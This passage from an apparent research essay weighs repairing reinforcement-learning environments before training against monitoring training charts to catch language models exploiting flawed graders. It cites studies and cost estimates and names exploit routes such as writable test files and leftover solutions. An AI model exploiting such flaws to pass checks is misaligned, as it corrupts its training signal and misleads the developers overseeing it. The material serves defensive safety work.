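One objection to early detection is that the money would be better spent fixing environments before training starts. A repair protects every later run, while someone has to watch the charts for as long as training lasts, and an alarm usually leads to a repair anyway. Repairs can also be cheap compared with the training they protect. Barber and Denain compare the usual price of a task, $200 to $2,000, with Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing over the task's lifetime. Even doubling the price of a typical task to make it robust could be worthwhile if a flaw would otherwise waste that computing.

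Barber and Denain's interviewees already consider robustness against reward exploitation the most important measure of quality. Yet graders rarely work on the first attempt, and one founder spoke of many rounds of checking. Barber and Denain say the main operational bottleneck is maintaining quality as production grows. Anthropic's experience is similar, since flawed environments remained in use even though every environment went through automated review.

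Some flaws will therefore pass review. A flaw can also pass because no available model can exploit it yet, and a more capable model can then find it later in training. Qi and his coauthors expect exploitation to become harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend attacking environments in advance, monitoring training transcripts, and using general techniques to limit the harm from exploits that these checks miss. Their 80 environments included some that reviewers had found exploitable and some that monitoring had caught during real runs. Anthropic does not report how many were found each way.

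The threshold example shows roughly how prevention and surveillance affect each other's value. Suppose that without charts, staff would notice an exploit only after 200 steps. Two outbreaks in 1,000 steps would then take up 8,000 hours, and repairs that prevented half of all outbreaks would save 4,000 of those. With the charts, the two outbreaks and the false alarms take up about 1,030 hours, and the same repairs would save only about 480 of those.

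The charts look like the better first investment on these numbers, partly because the comparison leaves out the cost of the monitor and assumes that the charts detect every outbreak. It also ignores exploits whose rate never changes, which a review before training is more likely to find. Prevention should therefore come first for flaws that a reviewer can recognize, such as writable test files or leftover solutions. Charts are worth using when new environments arrive faster than anyone can inspect them, and reviewers can use the alarms to choose which environments to inspect next.
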